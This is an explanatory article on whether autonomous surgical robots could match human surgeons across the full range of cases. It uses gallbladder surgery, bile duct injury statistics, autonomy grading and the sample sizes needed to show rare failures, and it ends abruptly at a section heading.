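# Can robots handle the full range of cases that skilled human practitioners handle?

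## The question and the main answers to it

Robots have worked in operating theatres since the 1990s, and surgeons used them in about 2.68 million operations in 2024, according to a surgical trainee's article in Future Medicine, *Three Years to Redundancy?* (2026). For the most part, the robot makes the surgeon's movements steadier, and the surgeon controls every movement from a console. Engineers are now building robots that perform parts of an operation with nobody at the controls, and some people expect such machines to replace surgeons outright. To do that, a robot would have to perform the usual operation well and also cope, as surgeons do, with patients whose bodies do not match the textbook, or pass those patients to someone who can. The same question arises in other skilled work that can injure people, from drawing blood to driving a taxi.

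Gallbladder removal shows the difficulty. The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, joins it to the main bile duct, which drains the liver into the gut, and a small artery supplies the gallbladder with blood. In a straightforward case, the operation follows a predictable sequence. The surgeon passes a camera and long instruments through small cuts in the belly and clears the fat from around the cystic duct and the artery until both are exposed. The surgeon then closes each with metal clips, cuts between the clips, peels the gallbladder off the liver and takes it out.

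In another patient, inflammation has swollen the tissue and stuck it to the bowel, so the layers no longer separate normally and the duct is hidden in scar. The duct may also run in the wrong place, for example alongside the main bile duct for some distance before joining it. A surgeon who mistakes one for the other cuts the tube that drains the liver, which is a rare but very serious injury. If a clip slips off the artery, blood covers the camera's view within seconds, and the surgeon has to find and close the vessel quickly without clipping the bile duct. Surgeons can respond to such problems by injecting dye and X-raying the ducts, leaving part of the gallbladder behind, opening the abdomen, calling a colleague, or stopping. None of these moves is part of the routine sequence, so a machine that had learned only the routine could not make them.

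### What a success rate leaves out

A surgeon's *case mix* is the full set of patients the surgeon sees, with easy and hard cases in their real proportions. An *edge case* is a rare or unusual situation that a system's design or training may not have covered. It is often a combination of familiar problems. A surgeon who has seen many inflamed gallbladders and many short ducts may still get into trouble when one patient has both and starts to bleed. Axel Krieger, who builds surgical robots at Johns Hopkins University, told Medical Design Briefs that gallbladder removal was a good test of a robot's adaptability because cases range from mild ones to those with severe scarring and unusual anatomy.

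A manufacturer can deal with that spread by narrowing the job. The *operating domain* is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work: for a gallbladder robot, perhaps adults having planned surgery, with no acute inflammation and no earlier operation in the upper abdomen. Everyone outside it goes to a surgeon. The share of arriving cases that the machine takes on is its *coverage*, and the share of those that end well is its *success on accepted cases*. If N patients arrive, the machine accepts A of them and brings S to a good end by itself, then S/N = (A/N) × (S/A), or in words:

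overall success by the machine = coverage × success on accepted cases.

If a machine starts an operation and a surgeon has to finish it, the operation counts as an accepted case but not as a success for the machine, however well the patient does.

The identity is simple algebra, but people easily forget it when they read a headline figure. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 patients are straightforward and 400 are difficult. Surgeons succeed with 597 of the first group and 388 of the second, or 98.5% overall. A robot accepts only the 600 straightforward patients and succeeds with 594, so its maker can truthfully advertise 99% against the surgeons' 98.5%. Yet on the same 600 patients the surgeons failed three times and the robot six, and the robot's overall success is 0.60 × 0.99, or 59.4%. If the hospital bought the robot and left the other 400 patients to the surgeons, total successes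 would fall from 985 to 982. The maker could raise the advertised figure further by having the robot accept only the 300 easiest patients. With one failure among them, success on accepted cases would rise to 99.7% while overall success would drop to 29.9%.

A machine that declines cases sensibly may be very safe, so declining a case is not in itself a fault. But the hospital still has to employ someone to treat the patients the machine turns away, who are likely to be the difficult ones. The *fallback* is what happens after the machine declines or stops, whether it halts safely or a person takes over. A fair comparison with human practitioners has to include the fallback.

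*Reliability* is the probability of performing without failure over a stated number of cases or hours in stated conditions. If a robot succeeds in 99% of the operations it accepts, and each outcome is independent of the others, it has about a 37% chance of completing a hundred operations without a failure (0.99^100). *Robustness* is how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those the robot's makers built or trained it for, such as a different camera, smoke from a cutting tool, or a patient with far more fat around the duct. A robot that lacks robustness can be highly reliable in one hospital but fail often in another where the equipment or patients differ.

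### Grades of autonomy

Arguments about surgical robots often use another measure, the *autonomy level*, which grades how much of a task the machine decides and performs itself. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) built on earlier proposals to set out a scale from 0 to 5. They applied it to the 49 surgical robots they found in the 2015 to 2023 records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale.

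| Level | Name | Division of work | Robots, of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon works without a robot | Outside the review |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement; the robot filters tremor, say, or limits where the tool can go | 42 (86%) |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The surgeon chooses a task and supplies its settings; the robot runs a preprogrammed action | 4 (8%) |
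| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for the individual patient; the surgeon picks or revises one; the robot carries it out | 3 (6%) |
| 4 | High-level autonomy | The robot selects the plan; the surgeon approves it and supervises; the robot can finish without help | 0 |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot plans and operates without approval and copes with all adverse conditions | 0 |

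One researcher on the team screened 37,981 database records by hand and checked the relevant FDA documents against manufacturers' websites. The team graded each robot by the most autonomous thing it could do, so a machine that automates one step of an operation gets its grade from that step, even if a surgeon does all the others by hand. The three robots at level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplant. The team based these grades on documents describing the robots' design, and found accompanying clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots.

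Other reviewers grade the same machines differently. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) put bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 and regard the cardiac pacemaker as level 5 "in all but name", since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved. Lee and colleagues note that the FDA, by contrast, has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, reasoning that a surgeon directly and continuously controls every system it has cleared. In Harvard Gazette's *Dr. Robot will see you now?*, Pierre Dupont, a professor of surgery at Harvard Medical School who develops heart-surgery robots, calls bone milling "a dumb form of automation" because a clinician decides beforehand exactly how much bone to remove and the robot follows the plan.

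They all agree on what the milling robot does, but Lee and colleagues look mainly at who draws up and chooses the plan, whereas Gumbs and colleagues look at whether a machine or a hand cuts the tissue. Either way, the grade indicates very little about the range of patients the robot can treat. An eye laser can get a 4 even though a surgeon decides that the patient is suitable, sets the laser's parameters and fixes the eye in place. Only level 5 is defined to include the full range, because it requires the robot to carry out the whole procedure, including preparation, and to handle every adverse condition without asking for help. A pacemaker does none of this. A robot can therefore get a high grade while handling only a narrow range of cases, and that range matters more than the grade for replacing a practitioner.

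### Three answers

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, gives the boldest answer. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. In *Elon Musk on AGI Timeline*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, Diamandis asked him when Optimus would be a better surgeon than the best surgeons. Musk said "three years", and that by then there would probably be more Optimus robots that were great surgeons than there were surgeons on Earth. He was more confident of four years than of three. He complained, fairly, that great surgeons are few, take a very long time to train, have limited hours and make mistakes.

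Musk bases the forecast itself on growth rates. He says a humanoid robot's usefulness is the product of three things that each grow exponentially (AI software, AI chips and mechanical dexterity), and that robots building robots will speed it up again. The product of exponentials is another exponential, whose growth rate is the sum of theirs, so if each factor doubled every year, usefulness would grow eightfold a year. Even if the premises hold, they don't show how general usefulness translates into a failure rate on inflamed gallbladders, and Musk cited no surgical result from Optimus in that conversation. His dates for the robot have slipped before. The Independent's *Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans* reports that he unveiled prototypes in 2022 and suggested that production models might follow in 2023, and that by 2024 he was giving 2026 as the date for selling them.

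Musk has a better argument in laser eye surgery. He said he would not want even the best ophthalmologist, with the steadiest hand, pointing a hand-held laser at his eye, and he expects the rest of surgery to go the same way (Fortune, 2026). Hardly anyone would disagree about the laser. The example shows that a machine can move more precisely than a human hand when a clinician has already examined and accepted the patient. This is evidence of success on accepted cases, but it doesn't support extending the claim to surgery in general, which depends on the range of cases robots can handle.

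Diamandis made an argument that does bear on unusual cases. He pointed out that patients ask surgeons how many times they have done an operation, and said that robots with a shared memory would pool their experience until every one of them had seen "every possible perturbation of everything". The argument has some merit. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a certain arrangement of ducts. A surgeon who removes 200 gallbladders a year for thirty years does 6,000 operations and will probably never see it, while a fleet of robots doing 500,000 a year would see it about fifty times annually. But "every possible" is an overstatement, because the possible combinations of variations multiply faster than cases arrive. The fleet would also have to do a great many operations before it had the experience that is supposed to make it safe.

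Krieger and Dupont give a second answer, that machines will take over bounded tasks step by step while people keep the rest. Krieger's laboratory trained a robot on recordings of surgeons, and it clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders, removed from the body, without human help. Krieger told Medical Design Briefs that his vision "isn't a future where robots replace surgeons". He compared surgery with cars, which acquired adaptive cruise control and lane keeping long before anyone considered removing the steering wheel. The robot might suture, clip or cut while the surgeon supervises and makes the higher-level decisions. He lists reliability first among the unsolved engineering problems, since a system must work consistently across thousands of cases and diverse anatomies.

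Dupont argues for the same policy on the grounds that clinicians lack practice. He told the Harvard Gazette that many see a particular procedure perhaps ten times a year, and that nobody does a complex task as well once a month as every day. In his view, a robot that behaved like an experienced colleague, explaining its next step and asking for an opinion, could improve their skill and let community hospitals offer treatments that now require a trip to a big city. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Dupont, cites evidence that success in one heart-valve repair improves noticeably after about 50 cases and that outcomes are still improving at 200.

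The same group sees little need to automate any procedure completely and would begin with the hardest parts. In the emergency removal of a clot from an artery in the brain, for example, getting into the blood vessel is the easiest step, and local staff can do it after modest training. Steering the wire through the vessels to the brain is the most difficult, so the group would give that step to the machine. Either the machine or local staff could remove the clot, perhaps with a distant specialist guiding the staff. This reverses the usual picture, in which the robot gets the easy work. But a step that is hard to do by hand isn't necessarily unusual. Threading a wire through a twisting artery can be very difficult and still happen in much the same way each time, so a machine might master it early.

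Many surgeons seem to expect a division of labour like this. In *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a group of surgeons and engineers, several at King's College London, predict that surgeons will move towards supervision, coordination and high-level decisions, with autonomous robots under human control. They also report that surgical AI models have so far been trained on too few cases, on the order of dozens, and that data from the operation itself are scarce and consist mostly of camera views of the anatomy. The shared memory that Diamandis describes therefore contains very little so far.

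The third answer is that rare and open-ended situations will need a person for as long as anyone can foresee. Its clearest named defender is Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, who told The Independent that Musk's claim was "not credible". He said there is "too much human variability to permit accurate programming", and that it will take years to show, by comparing outcomes, that robots are as good. He also said some surgery "borders on art", and that programming robots for plastic surgery, burns and the repair of injuries may prove impossible "for many many years". Caplan does expect robot doctors eventually, so he is disputing how soon they will arrive and which work they will be able to do. His argument rests more on the variety of patients than on any special property of human judgement.

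Caplan's point about comparing outcomes is the strongest in his reply, because it holds however capable the robot is. His point about programming is weaker against the newest machines, because nobody writes out rules for every gallbladder when a robot learns by imitating surgeons. Variety too great for a programmer to cover might only mean that the robot needs more examples. Caplan also said that robot drivers still cannot navigate city streets safely. Driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several American cities when he said it, so his comparison depends entirely on whether they were doing so safely, which can be checked against records.

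The surgical trainee writing in Future Medicine reaches a similar conclusion. Operating on a living patient means reaching the site, dealing with bleeding and responding to unforeseen events, problems that did not arise with the eight ex vivo gallbladders. The trainee also recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 2016 that machines would replace radiologists by 2021, but the number of radiologists in Britain has since grown by about 5% a year. One failed forecast is weak evidence against another, but it shows that machines can read scans well while the number of radiologists keeps growing.

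The trainee's essay contains another argument that no test of a robot could settle. Surgeons also talk to patients, make ethical judgements and take responsibility for the result, so the trainee expects surgery to remain "fundamentally human" even if the technical obstacles are overcome. Gumbs and colleagues, who think autonomous devices are already an accepted fact of medicine, likewise want the surgeon to keep final authority at every step. That view is about who ought to be responsible, and it should not count as evidence that robots will fail, because a person could hold it even about a robot that never failed.

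### What divides them

Leaving aside the question of responsibility, the disagreement depends on four factual questions. The first is how varied the cases are. If nearly all gallbladder operations fall into some hundreds of recurring patterns, a robot that has learned those patterns can handle nearly every case, and Musk's answer becomes plausible, though not necessarily his date. If the unusual cases are mostly unlike one another, each new thousand patients will include problems that the last thousand did not, and Caplan's caution will still be justified after a great deal of progress.

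It is also unclear whether anyone can measure rare failures before they have happened to many people. Krieger's thousands of cases and Caplan's years of comparison both refer to this problem. Eight successes in eight operations are consistent with a robot that fails once in ten thousand operations, but also with one that fails once in twenty.

The step-by-step answer assumes that somebody or something will notice when a case has left the operating domain. A scan before surgery sometimes shows this, but often the trouble appears halfway through, and then the machine has to recognise it. Dupont told the Harvard Gazette that a system "needs to recognize when it's out of its depth" and that this is still a research topic. A robot without this ability will accept every case, so its coverage will look excellent until failures appear. Musk's answer avoids most of this problem, because a robot that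 handles every case doesn't need to recognise its limits.

The last difficulty is handing control to a person. Yang and colleagues propose that a remotely supervised robot pause when it detects a fault, and that local staff be trained in how and when to step in. A self-driving taxi in difficulty can often pull over and wait, but if a clip slips off an artery during surgery, the patient loses blood while the robot waits. The surgeon, who may have spent the past hour watching a screen, then has seconds to find the vessel.

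## What human practitioners handle, and how often they fail

On the best available count, about one patient in four has an atypical cystic duct or gallbladder artery. *Intraoperative Variations of Cystic Artery and Duct in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Triantafyllou, Gondorf and colleagues, 2026) pooled 27 studies of 9,618 patients, in which surgeons recorded what they saw during laparoscopic cholecystectomy (keyhole removal of the gallbladder). The artery was typical in 86% of patients and the duct in 89%. If the two vary independently, both are typical in about 77%.

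Some of the variants can mislead the surgeon. In 6% of patients, the artery to the right side of the liver looped into the small area that the surgeon has to clear, where it is easy to mistake for the gallbladder's artery. A second gallbladder artery was present in 7%. The cystic duct was less than two centimetres long in 5%, and in 1% a duct draining the right side of the liver crossed the area to be cleared.

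These figures are rough. Only five of the studies, with 2,068 patients, reported on the duct, and the data are compatible with anywhere from 74% to 98% of people having a typical one. The figures also depend heavily on what counts as a variant. The review *When Critical View of Safety Fails* says half of all patients have some variation in how the cystic duct joins the main duct. Still, a surgeon who has done several hundred operations will probably have met every variant in the previous paragraph, and so would a machine trained on several hundred recordings. A doubled cystic duct is far rarer. It appeared in none of the 27 studies, and Triantafyllou and colleagues cite a count of 16 cases worldwide.

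Disease adds to the variety of cases. *Utilisation of an operative difficulty grading scale for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Griffiths, Hodson and colleagues, 2018) used data on 8,820 patients from 166 British hospitals, collected over two months in 2014. Surgeons graded each operation on a scale published in 1995 by Ahmad Nassar, one of the paper's authors. The scale covers the gallbladder, the duct and artery, and the adhesions (scar tissue that sticks organs together), and the worst finding sets the grade. Conversion means switching from keyhole to open surgery.

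| Grade | What the surgeon finds | Share of patients | Converted | Bile duct injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floppy gallbladder; thin, clear duct and artery | 40.6% | 0.2% | 1 |
| 2 | Gallbladder packed with stones or swollen with mucus; fat around the duct and artery | 30.0% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 3 | Acute inflammation or scarring; abnormal anatomy, or a short, wide or hidden duct; dense adhesions | 20.4% | 3.7% | 3 |
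| 4 | Gallbladder hidden, gangrenous or full of pus; duct and artery impossible to make out | 9.0% | 27.2% | 13 |

The hardest 9% of patients accounted for 72% of the conversions to open surgery and 13 of the 22 duct injuries in graded operations. A robot restricted to grades 1 and 2 could take 71% of patients and avoid most of the danger, but surgeons don't know the grade until the camera is inside. Scans help only partly. Surgeons converted 5.9% of operations when ultrasound had shown a thickened gallbladder wall and 2.0% when it had not, but the second group was twice as large, so about two in five conversions happened in patients whose scan had shown no thickening.

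The mix of cases also varies from place to place. *Predictive factors of surgical difficulty in laparoscopic cholecystectomy in a secondary hospital* (2026) reports that surgeons at a single hospital rated 41% of 697 operations grade 3 or above, compared with 29% in the British data. The same robot would therefore be able to handle a different share of cases in each setting.

### Checking the anatomy and changing the plan

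Surgeons have a standard check against cutting the wrong tube, the *critical view of safety*, which Steven Strasberg introduced in 1995. Before cutting, the surgeon clears all the fat and scar from the triangle between the cystic duct, the main duct and the liver, and frees the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver. Exactly two structures should then be visible entering the gallbladder. The check works from the gallbladder outwards, so it doesn't rely on the duct and artery being in their usual places.

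Triantafyllou and colleagues report that more than 90% of duct injuries come from mistaking one structure for another. They also cite pooled data in which the injury rate fell to 0.09% when surgeons achieved the critical view. That low rate must partly reflect easier patients, because the view is hardest to get in inflamed patients, who are most at risk. But the check should still appeal to robot builders, because it replaces the vague question of whether a patient is unusual with three conditions that can be checked on camera.

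Surgeons can also achieve the critical view of safety and still encounter unexpected anatomy. *A Case Report of a Double-Lumen Cystic Duct During Cholecystectomy* by Garza-Castillo, Navarro Baez and colleagues (2026) describes an operation on an 18-year-old woman in which surgeons achieved the critical view, cut what looked like an ordinary cystic duct, and found two channels inside it. More care in meeting the view's three conditions would not have revealed this beforehand.

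When surgeons cannot get this view, they may start from the far end of the gallbladder and work back towards the ducts, or they may stop, open the abdomen or leave behind the part that is stuck to the ducts. Part of the skill is judging when to give up the original goal of removing the whole gallbladder in order to keep the main bile duct intact, which is more important.

If testers count only complete removals as successes, a robot that continues through scar tissue will outscore one that stops, until it cuts a duct. A fair test would give credit for a well-judged partial removal, whether a surgeon or a robot performs it. If the operation has to be converted to open surgery, a robot built only for keyhole work cannot open the abdomen, so a person has to take over.

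Conversion is fairly common. Blohm, Sandblom and colleagues (2022) analysed 154,934 operations performed between 2007 and 2019, using the Swedish national registry, in *Relationship between surgical volume and outcomes in elective and acute cholecystectomy*. Surgeons converted 3.8% of planned operations and 10.5% of acute ones, compared with 3.4% overall in the British study. Blohm and colleagues point out that surgeons may convert because they are experienced and willing to reconsider, or because they lack the skill to finish by keyhole. Both probably happen. In acute surgery, surgeons who did nine or fewer of these operations a year had 2.4 times the odds of converting, or of operating openly from the start, compared with those who did more than 33.

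### How often surgeons injure the bile duct

The British surgeons injured a main bile duct in 23 of 8,615 operations, or 0.27%. In Sweden the rate was 0.3% for planned operations and 0.4% for acute ones. Other published rates vary much more widely, mainly because studies count different injuries in different patients, so any comparison with robots has to specify which human rate it uses. The meta-analysis *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* lists a British rate of 0.09% among 572,223 patients, which includes only injuries that needed reconstruction, and a New Zealand rate of 3.28% among 183 patients who had already had stones cleared from the main duct.

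The rate of bile duct injury during gallbladder removal fell from 0.69% in the late 1990s to 0.22% in 2010–2014, according to an analysis of 307,788 cases cited in *Validation of the new "Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification" system*. It is unclear whether surgeons can improve much further. Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) used ideas from cognitive psychology to study 252 injuries in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*. They suggested that one to five injuries per thousand operations may be close to the limit of human performance on so complex a task, as quoted in Hugh (2008), *Psychology and Heuristics of Cholecystectomy Related Bile Duct Injury*.

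There are good reasons to suspect that surgeons under-report their mistakes and that the true human rate is higher. Surgeons often don't notice the injury during the operation; in one group of 49 injured patients, they missed 70% of the injuries. A damaged duct may also narrow slowly and cause trouble long after the 30 days for which the British and Swedish studies followed patients. Some countries had no national figure until recently. Klos, Gregořík and colleagues (2023) began their study, *Major iatrogenic bile duct injury during elective cholecystectomy*, because nobody knew the Czech rate.

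The larger datasets are less likely to miss injuries than the objection implies. The Swedish registry covers about 94.5% of the country's gallbladder removals, and a local coordinator goes through the medical records after 30 days. Independent reviewers check the registry at least every third year, and they have found 97% of entries correct and no serious adverse events missing. Even if the registry missed half of all injuries, the true rate would still be only 0.6% to 0.8%. A correction of that size could greatly affect a comparison with a robot that had a proven rate of 0.5%, but not with one that has done eight operations, which are too few to establish a rate that low.

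Under-reporting of surgeons' errors would make the comparison unfair to the robot. A robot can record video and every movement it makes, so investigators may find nearly all its errors but only some of the surgeons'. A fair comparison would use the same definition of injury and length of follow-up for both, and have the same people review video of both.

### How much practitioners differ

An average rate also hides large differences between surgeons. *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) provides the best-known evidence. Twenty Michigan surgeons each submitted one video of a keyhole gastric bypass, an operation for obesity. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated each video for technical skill from 1 to 5, and the average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers compared these ratings with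 the results of 10,343 patients in an externally audited registry, adjusting for the patients' risks. Among patients of the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons, 14.5% had complications and 0.26% died, compared with 5.2% and 0.05% for the highest-rated quarter.

Twenty surgeons is a small sample, and each chose the video to be rated. In later work on similar ratings, *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* reports that ratings for gastric bypass did not predict complications after sleeve gastrectomy, another operation for obesity. Complication rates were about 6% in all the groups. Mathias (2016), in *Bariatric surgeon skill not linked to late outcomes*, reports that weight loss and most other results after a year were also about the same for patients of surgeons rated in the top and bottom quarters. A good rating on one operation is therefore weak evidence about performance on another, for people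 as well as machines.

For gallbladders, the clearest contrast is between the British average and Nassar's own results. Griffiths and colleagues also analysed 4,089 operations that he managed as consultant between 1992 and 2014. His cases were harder, with 15% at grade 4 or above compared with 9% nationally. His patients had 27 conversions to open surgery and 2 duct injuries, compared with about 205 and 14 expected at the national rates for each grade.

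Surgeons assign the grades themselves, so some of the gap may come from Nassar grading more severely than others. He also X-rayed the ducts in 89% of operations, compared with 12% nationally. Two injuries in 4,089 operations are statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 0.18%, within the range that Way and colleagues thought close to the human limit. The difference in conversion rates is harder to explain away. Nassar converted 3.4% of his hardest cases, while surgeons nationally converted 27.2% of theirs. One surgeon may therefore be able to manage a gallbladder that would force another to change the plan.

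Keeping surgical patients alive takes more than skill in operating. *Failure to rescue* means the death of a patient who has had a complication after surgery. *Post-Operative Care of the Cancer Patient* traces the idea to a 1992 study of roughly 6,000 gallbladder and prostate operations, in which such deaths were linked more to the characteristics of the hospital than to those of the patient. Among 84,730 American patients from 2005 to 2007, complications were about equally common in the hospitals with the lowest death rates (26.9% of patients) and the highest (24.6%). But among patients with a major complication, 12.5% died in the low-mortality hospitals and 21.4% in the high-mortality ones.

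The pattern has exceptions. *Failure to Rescue After Resection of Perhilar Cholangiocarcinoma* reports wide variation in both major complications (19% to 87%) and failure to rescue (11% to 50%) across 27 centres that remove this rare bile duct cancer. In *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026) examined 41,506 Swiss patients with serious complications. After adjusting for patients' risks, they found that the odds of death differed 3.1-fold between the best and worst hospitals. Differences between hospitals explained only 3.4% of the total variation in deaths, because the severity of patients' illness matters far more, but the researchers still attribute about 1,045 deaths over five years to worse-than-average hospitals.

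A robot could have the same complication rate as surgeons and still leave patients worse off if nobody took over the surgeon's role in spotting and treating them afterwards. A trial that ended when the robot closed the wound would not measure this harm.

### How experts notice the unusual

Psychologists' standard account is that experienced people decide quickly by recognising a situation as a familiar type, which suggests an action that will probably work, so they don't need to compare alternatives. This idea, called *recognition-primed* decision-making, grew out of interviews with 26 firefighters who had an average of 23 years' experience. The review *How do surgeons make intraoperative decisions* suggests that surgeons may use this strategy along with three others: following a rule, comparing options and inventing something new. It also reports that very few studies had directly examined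 surgeons' decisions during operations.

Recognition can fail when something resembles a familiar pattern but is actually something else. A surgeon who expects to see the cystic duct may mistake the main bile duct for it and then interpret everything that follows based on that mistake. In *Influence of Confirmation Bias on Intra-Operative Identification of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Stewart and Way studied this tendency in 280 injuries. They define confirmation bias as noticing the findings that support a belief and ignoring those that contradict it.

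Carol-anne Moulton, a surgeon at the University of Toronto, argues that experts stay out of trouble by leaving automatic mode in time. For *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (2010), Moulton, Regehr and colleagues interviewed 28 surgeons and watched five liver, pancreas and bile duct surgeons through 29 operations, 147 hours in all. Slowing down ranged from stopping the operation altogether to what the researchers called "fine-tuning", in which surgeons carried on while attending to some minor event. The researchers also saw "drifting", when a surgeon stayed in automatic mode and made an error or nearly did. A companion paper, *'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010), separates slowdowns that surgeons plan, for instance because of an abnormal scan, from those forced by surprises, such as a tumour stuck to its surroundings.

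*Thinking like an expert* (Cristancho, Apramian and colleagues, 2015) uses 32 interviews to build a similar model, in which the surgeon keeps reassessing the situation during the operation. These studies describe the skill well but don't measure it. Interviews depend on memory and on what surgeons can put into words. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* notes that Moulton's group chose surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgement, so the results may describe ordinary surgeons less well. The studies also don't report how often surgeons fail to slow down when they should, which is the figure a robot's designer would most like to have.

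That figure may be hard to obtain even in principle. Laurent St-Martin, a researcher in Moulton's laboratory, showed edited videos of gallbladder operations to ten surgeons who had each done more than 250, and asked them to think aloud. They agreed on some of the moments that called for concern but differed considerably on others, and St-Martin suggests there may be no "gold standard" of judgement. If there is none, testers could still measure whether a robot harmed the patient, but they would have no agreed answer for whether it stopped at the right moment.

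### Which human to compare with

Suppose a robot injured the bile duct in one in 300 operations, or 0.33%, on the same mix of patients that surgeons treat. Whether that is good enough depends on which surgeons it is compared with. The rates below for busy and less busy surgeons are rough estimates, calculated from the Swedish average and the odds that Blohm and colleagues report for planned operations.

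| Human benchmark | Injury rate | Robot at 0.33% |
|---|---|---|
| Average surgeon in Sweden | 0.3% | About equal |
| Surgeon with more than 33 operations a year | About 0.23% | Nearly half as many injuries again |
| Surgeon with 10 to 19 operations a year | About 0.36% | Slightly better |
| Nassar's series | 0.05% | About seven times worse |
| No surgeon | No injury, but no operation either | Depends on the harm of going untreated |

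Several of these gaps are so small that confirming them would take a very large number of operations.

The average practitioner is the natural benchmark for a claim about replacing the profession. If robots did every operation with an injury rate below the surgeons' average, fewer patients overall would be injured. But patients of the best surgeons would be injured more often, and a hospital with good surgeons would have no reason to replace them with robots.

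One argument for judging robots against the best practitioner is that patients deserve the safest known care. Another is that a manufacturer who copies a mediocre surgeon into thousands of machines entrenches mediocre care. But most patients will never be treated by the best surgeon, and rejecting a robot because it falls short of Nassar would leave many of them with someone worse than the robot. If the best results come partly from habits such as routine X-rays of the ducts, it might be quicker to teach those habits to other surgeons.

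For a particular patient, the relevant alternative to a robot is the practitioner available in that hospital on that day. This is the best benchmark for deciding whether to use a robot in a given place, but people can abuse it. For example, a health system could let a rural surgical service deteriorate and then present a poor robot as an improvement. Availability also depends on choices, since a hospital can transfer a patient or call in a colleague. Surgeons who leave most operations to a machine may also lose skill, which would lower the benchmark.

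When no practitioner is available, even a fairly dangerous robot might be better than no treatment. This argument is strongest for emergencies such as a clot in the brain and weaker for gallstones, because many patients can wait or travel. But a place without a surgeon also has nobody to open the abdomen if the robot can't finish the operation, and British surgeons converted to open surgery in more than a quarter of their grade 4 operations.

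Any comparison between a robot and human surgeons has to use similar patients, whichever surgeons serve as the benchmark. In the British data, surgeons injured the duct in 6 of 6,132 operations at grades 1 and 2, or about 0.1%. A robot that operated only on such patients and injured 0.2% of them would have a lower injury rate than the national average of 0.27%, but about twice the rate of surgeons operating on comparable patients.

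Injury rates also vary with the surgeon's equipment. In the American study *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, the injury rate was 0.72% when surgeons operated through a robot and 0.23% when they used ordinary keyhole instruments. The ratio was about three to one in low-, medium- and high-risk patients. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so the difference doesn't prove that the equipment caused the injuries. But a manufacturer could use surgeons at robotic consoles as the benchmark and say that the robot in the table halves the injury rate, even though it would injure more patients than surgeons using ordinary keyhole instruments.

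## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

Testers can't observe a robot's chance of injuring a patient directly. They have to infer it from a record of operations. Suppose the chance is p in every operation and no outcome affects another. The robot then has a chance of (1 − p)^n of completing n operations without an injury. If it does complete them, testers can ask how large p could be before such a clean record became implausible. By convention they draw the line at 5% and solve

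(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This value is the 95% *confidence bound*, the highest true failure rate still compatible with the results. All eight attempts on pig gallbladders succeeded, so n is 8 and the bound is 31%. These results show only that the true success rate is at least about 69%.

For longer records, the equation simplifies to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p when p is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients, as a caution against reports of zero complications. After 100 operations without a complication, the true rate could still be 3%.

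Surgeons injure the bile duct in about 0.3% of gallbladder removals. To show that a robot's rate is below that, testers need about 1,000 operations without an injury. They need about 1,580 if one patient is injured and about 2,580 if three are. They also have to set the number of operations beforehand, because a manufacturer who extends the test after each injury gets extra chances to pass.

Many robots that are safer than surgeons would also fail a test this short. A robot with a true injury rate of 0.15%, half the surgeons' rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. Even a robot with a tenth of the surgeons' rate would fail about a quarter of the time. A longer test that allows some injuries is fairer. With 6,500 operations and a limit of 12 injuries, a robot with half the surgeons' rate would pass about 81% of the time, and one no better than surgeons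 would pass about 5% of the time.

That calculation treats the surgeons' 0.3% as a known quantity that applies to the same patients, and published human rates rarely meet that condition. The alternative is a trial that assigns patients at random to a robot or a surgeon. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two injury rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its *power*). For a fall from 0.3% to 0.15%, the formula gives about 15,660 patients per group, or more than 31,000 in all. About 47 of the surgeons' patients and 23 of the robot's would be injured on average, so the comparison would depend on about 70 injuries.

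A less ambitious claim takes fewer patients to support. If the robot and the surgeons really have the same 0.3% injury rate, a trial with about 5,200 patients per group has an 80% chance of showing that the robot's rate is no more than 0.3 percentage points higher. Even if the trial showed this, the robot could still injure nearly twice as many patients as the surgeons do.

All these numbers hold only if the tested patients resemble those the robot will treat later. A robot that operates only on the easier patients would need about 3,000 injury-free operations to show that it matches the surgeons' rate of about 0.1%. The outcomes must also be independent, but operations in one hospital share staff, equipment and local habits, so their outcomes tend to be alike. If the correlation between outcomes in the same hospital is only 0.01, the standard correction makes 1,000 operations spread evenly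 over ten hospitals equivalent to about 500 independent ones.

### Many steps in a row

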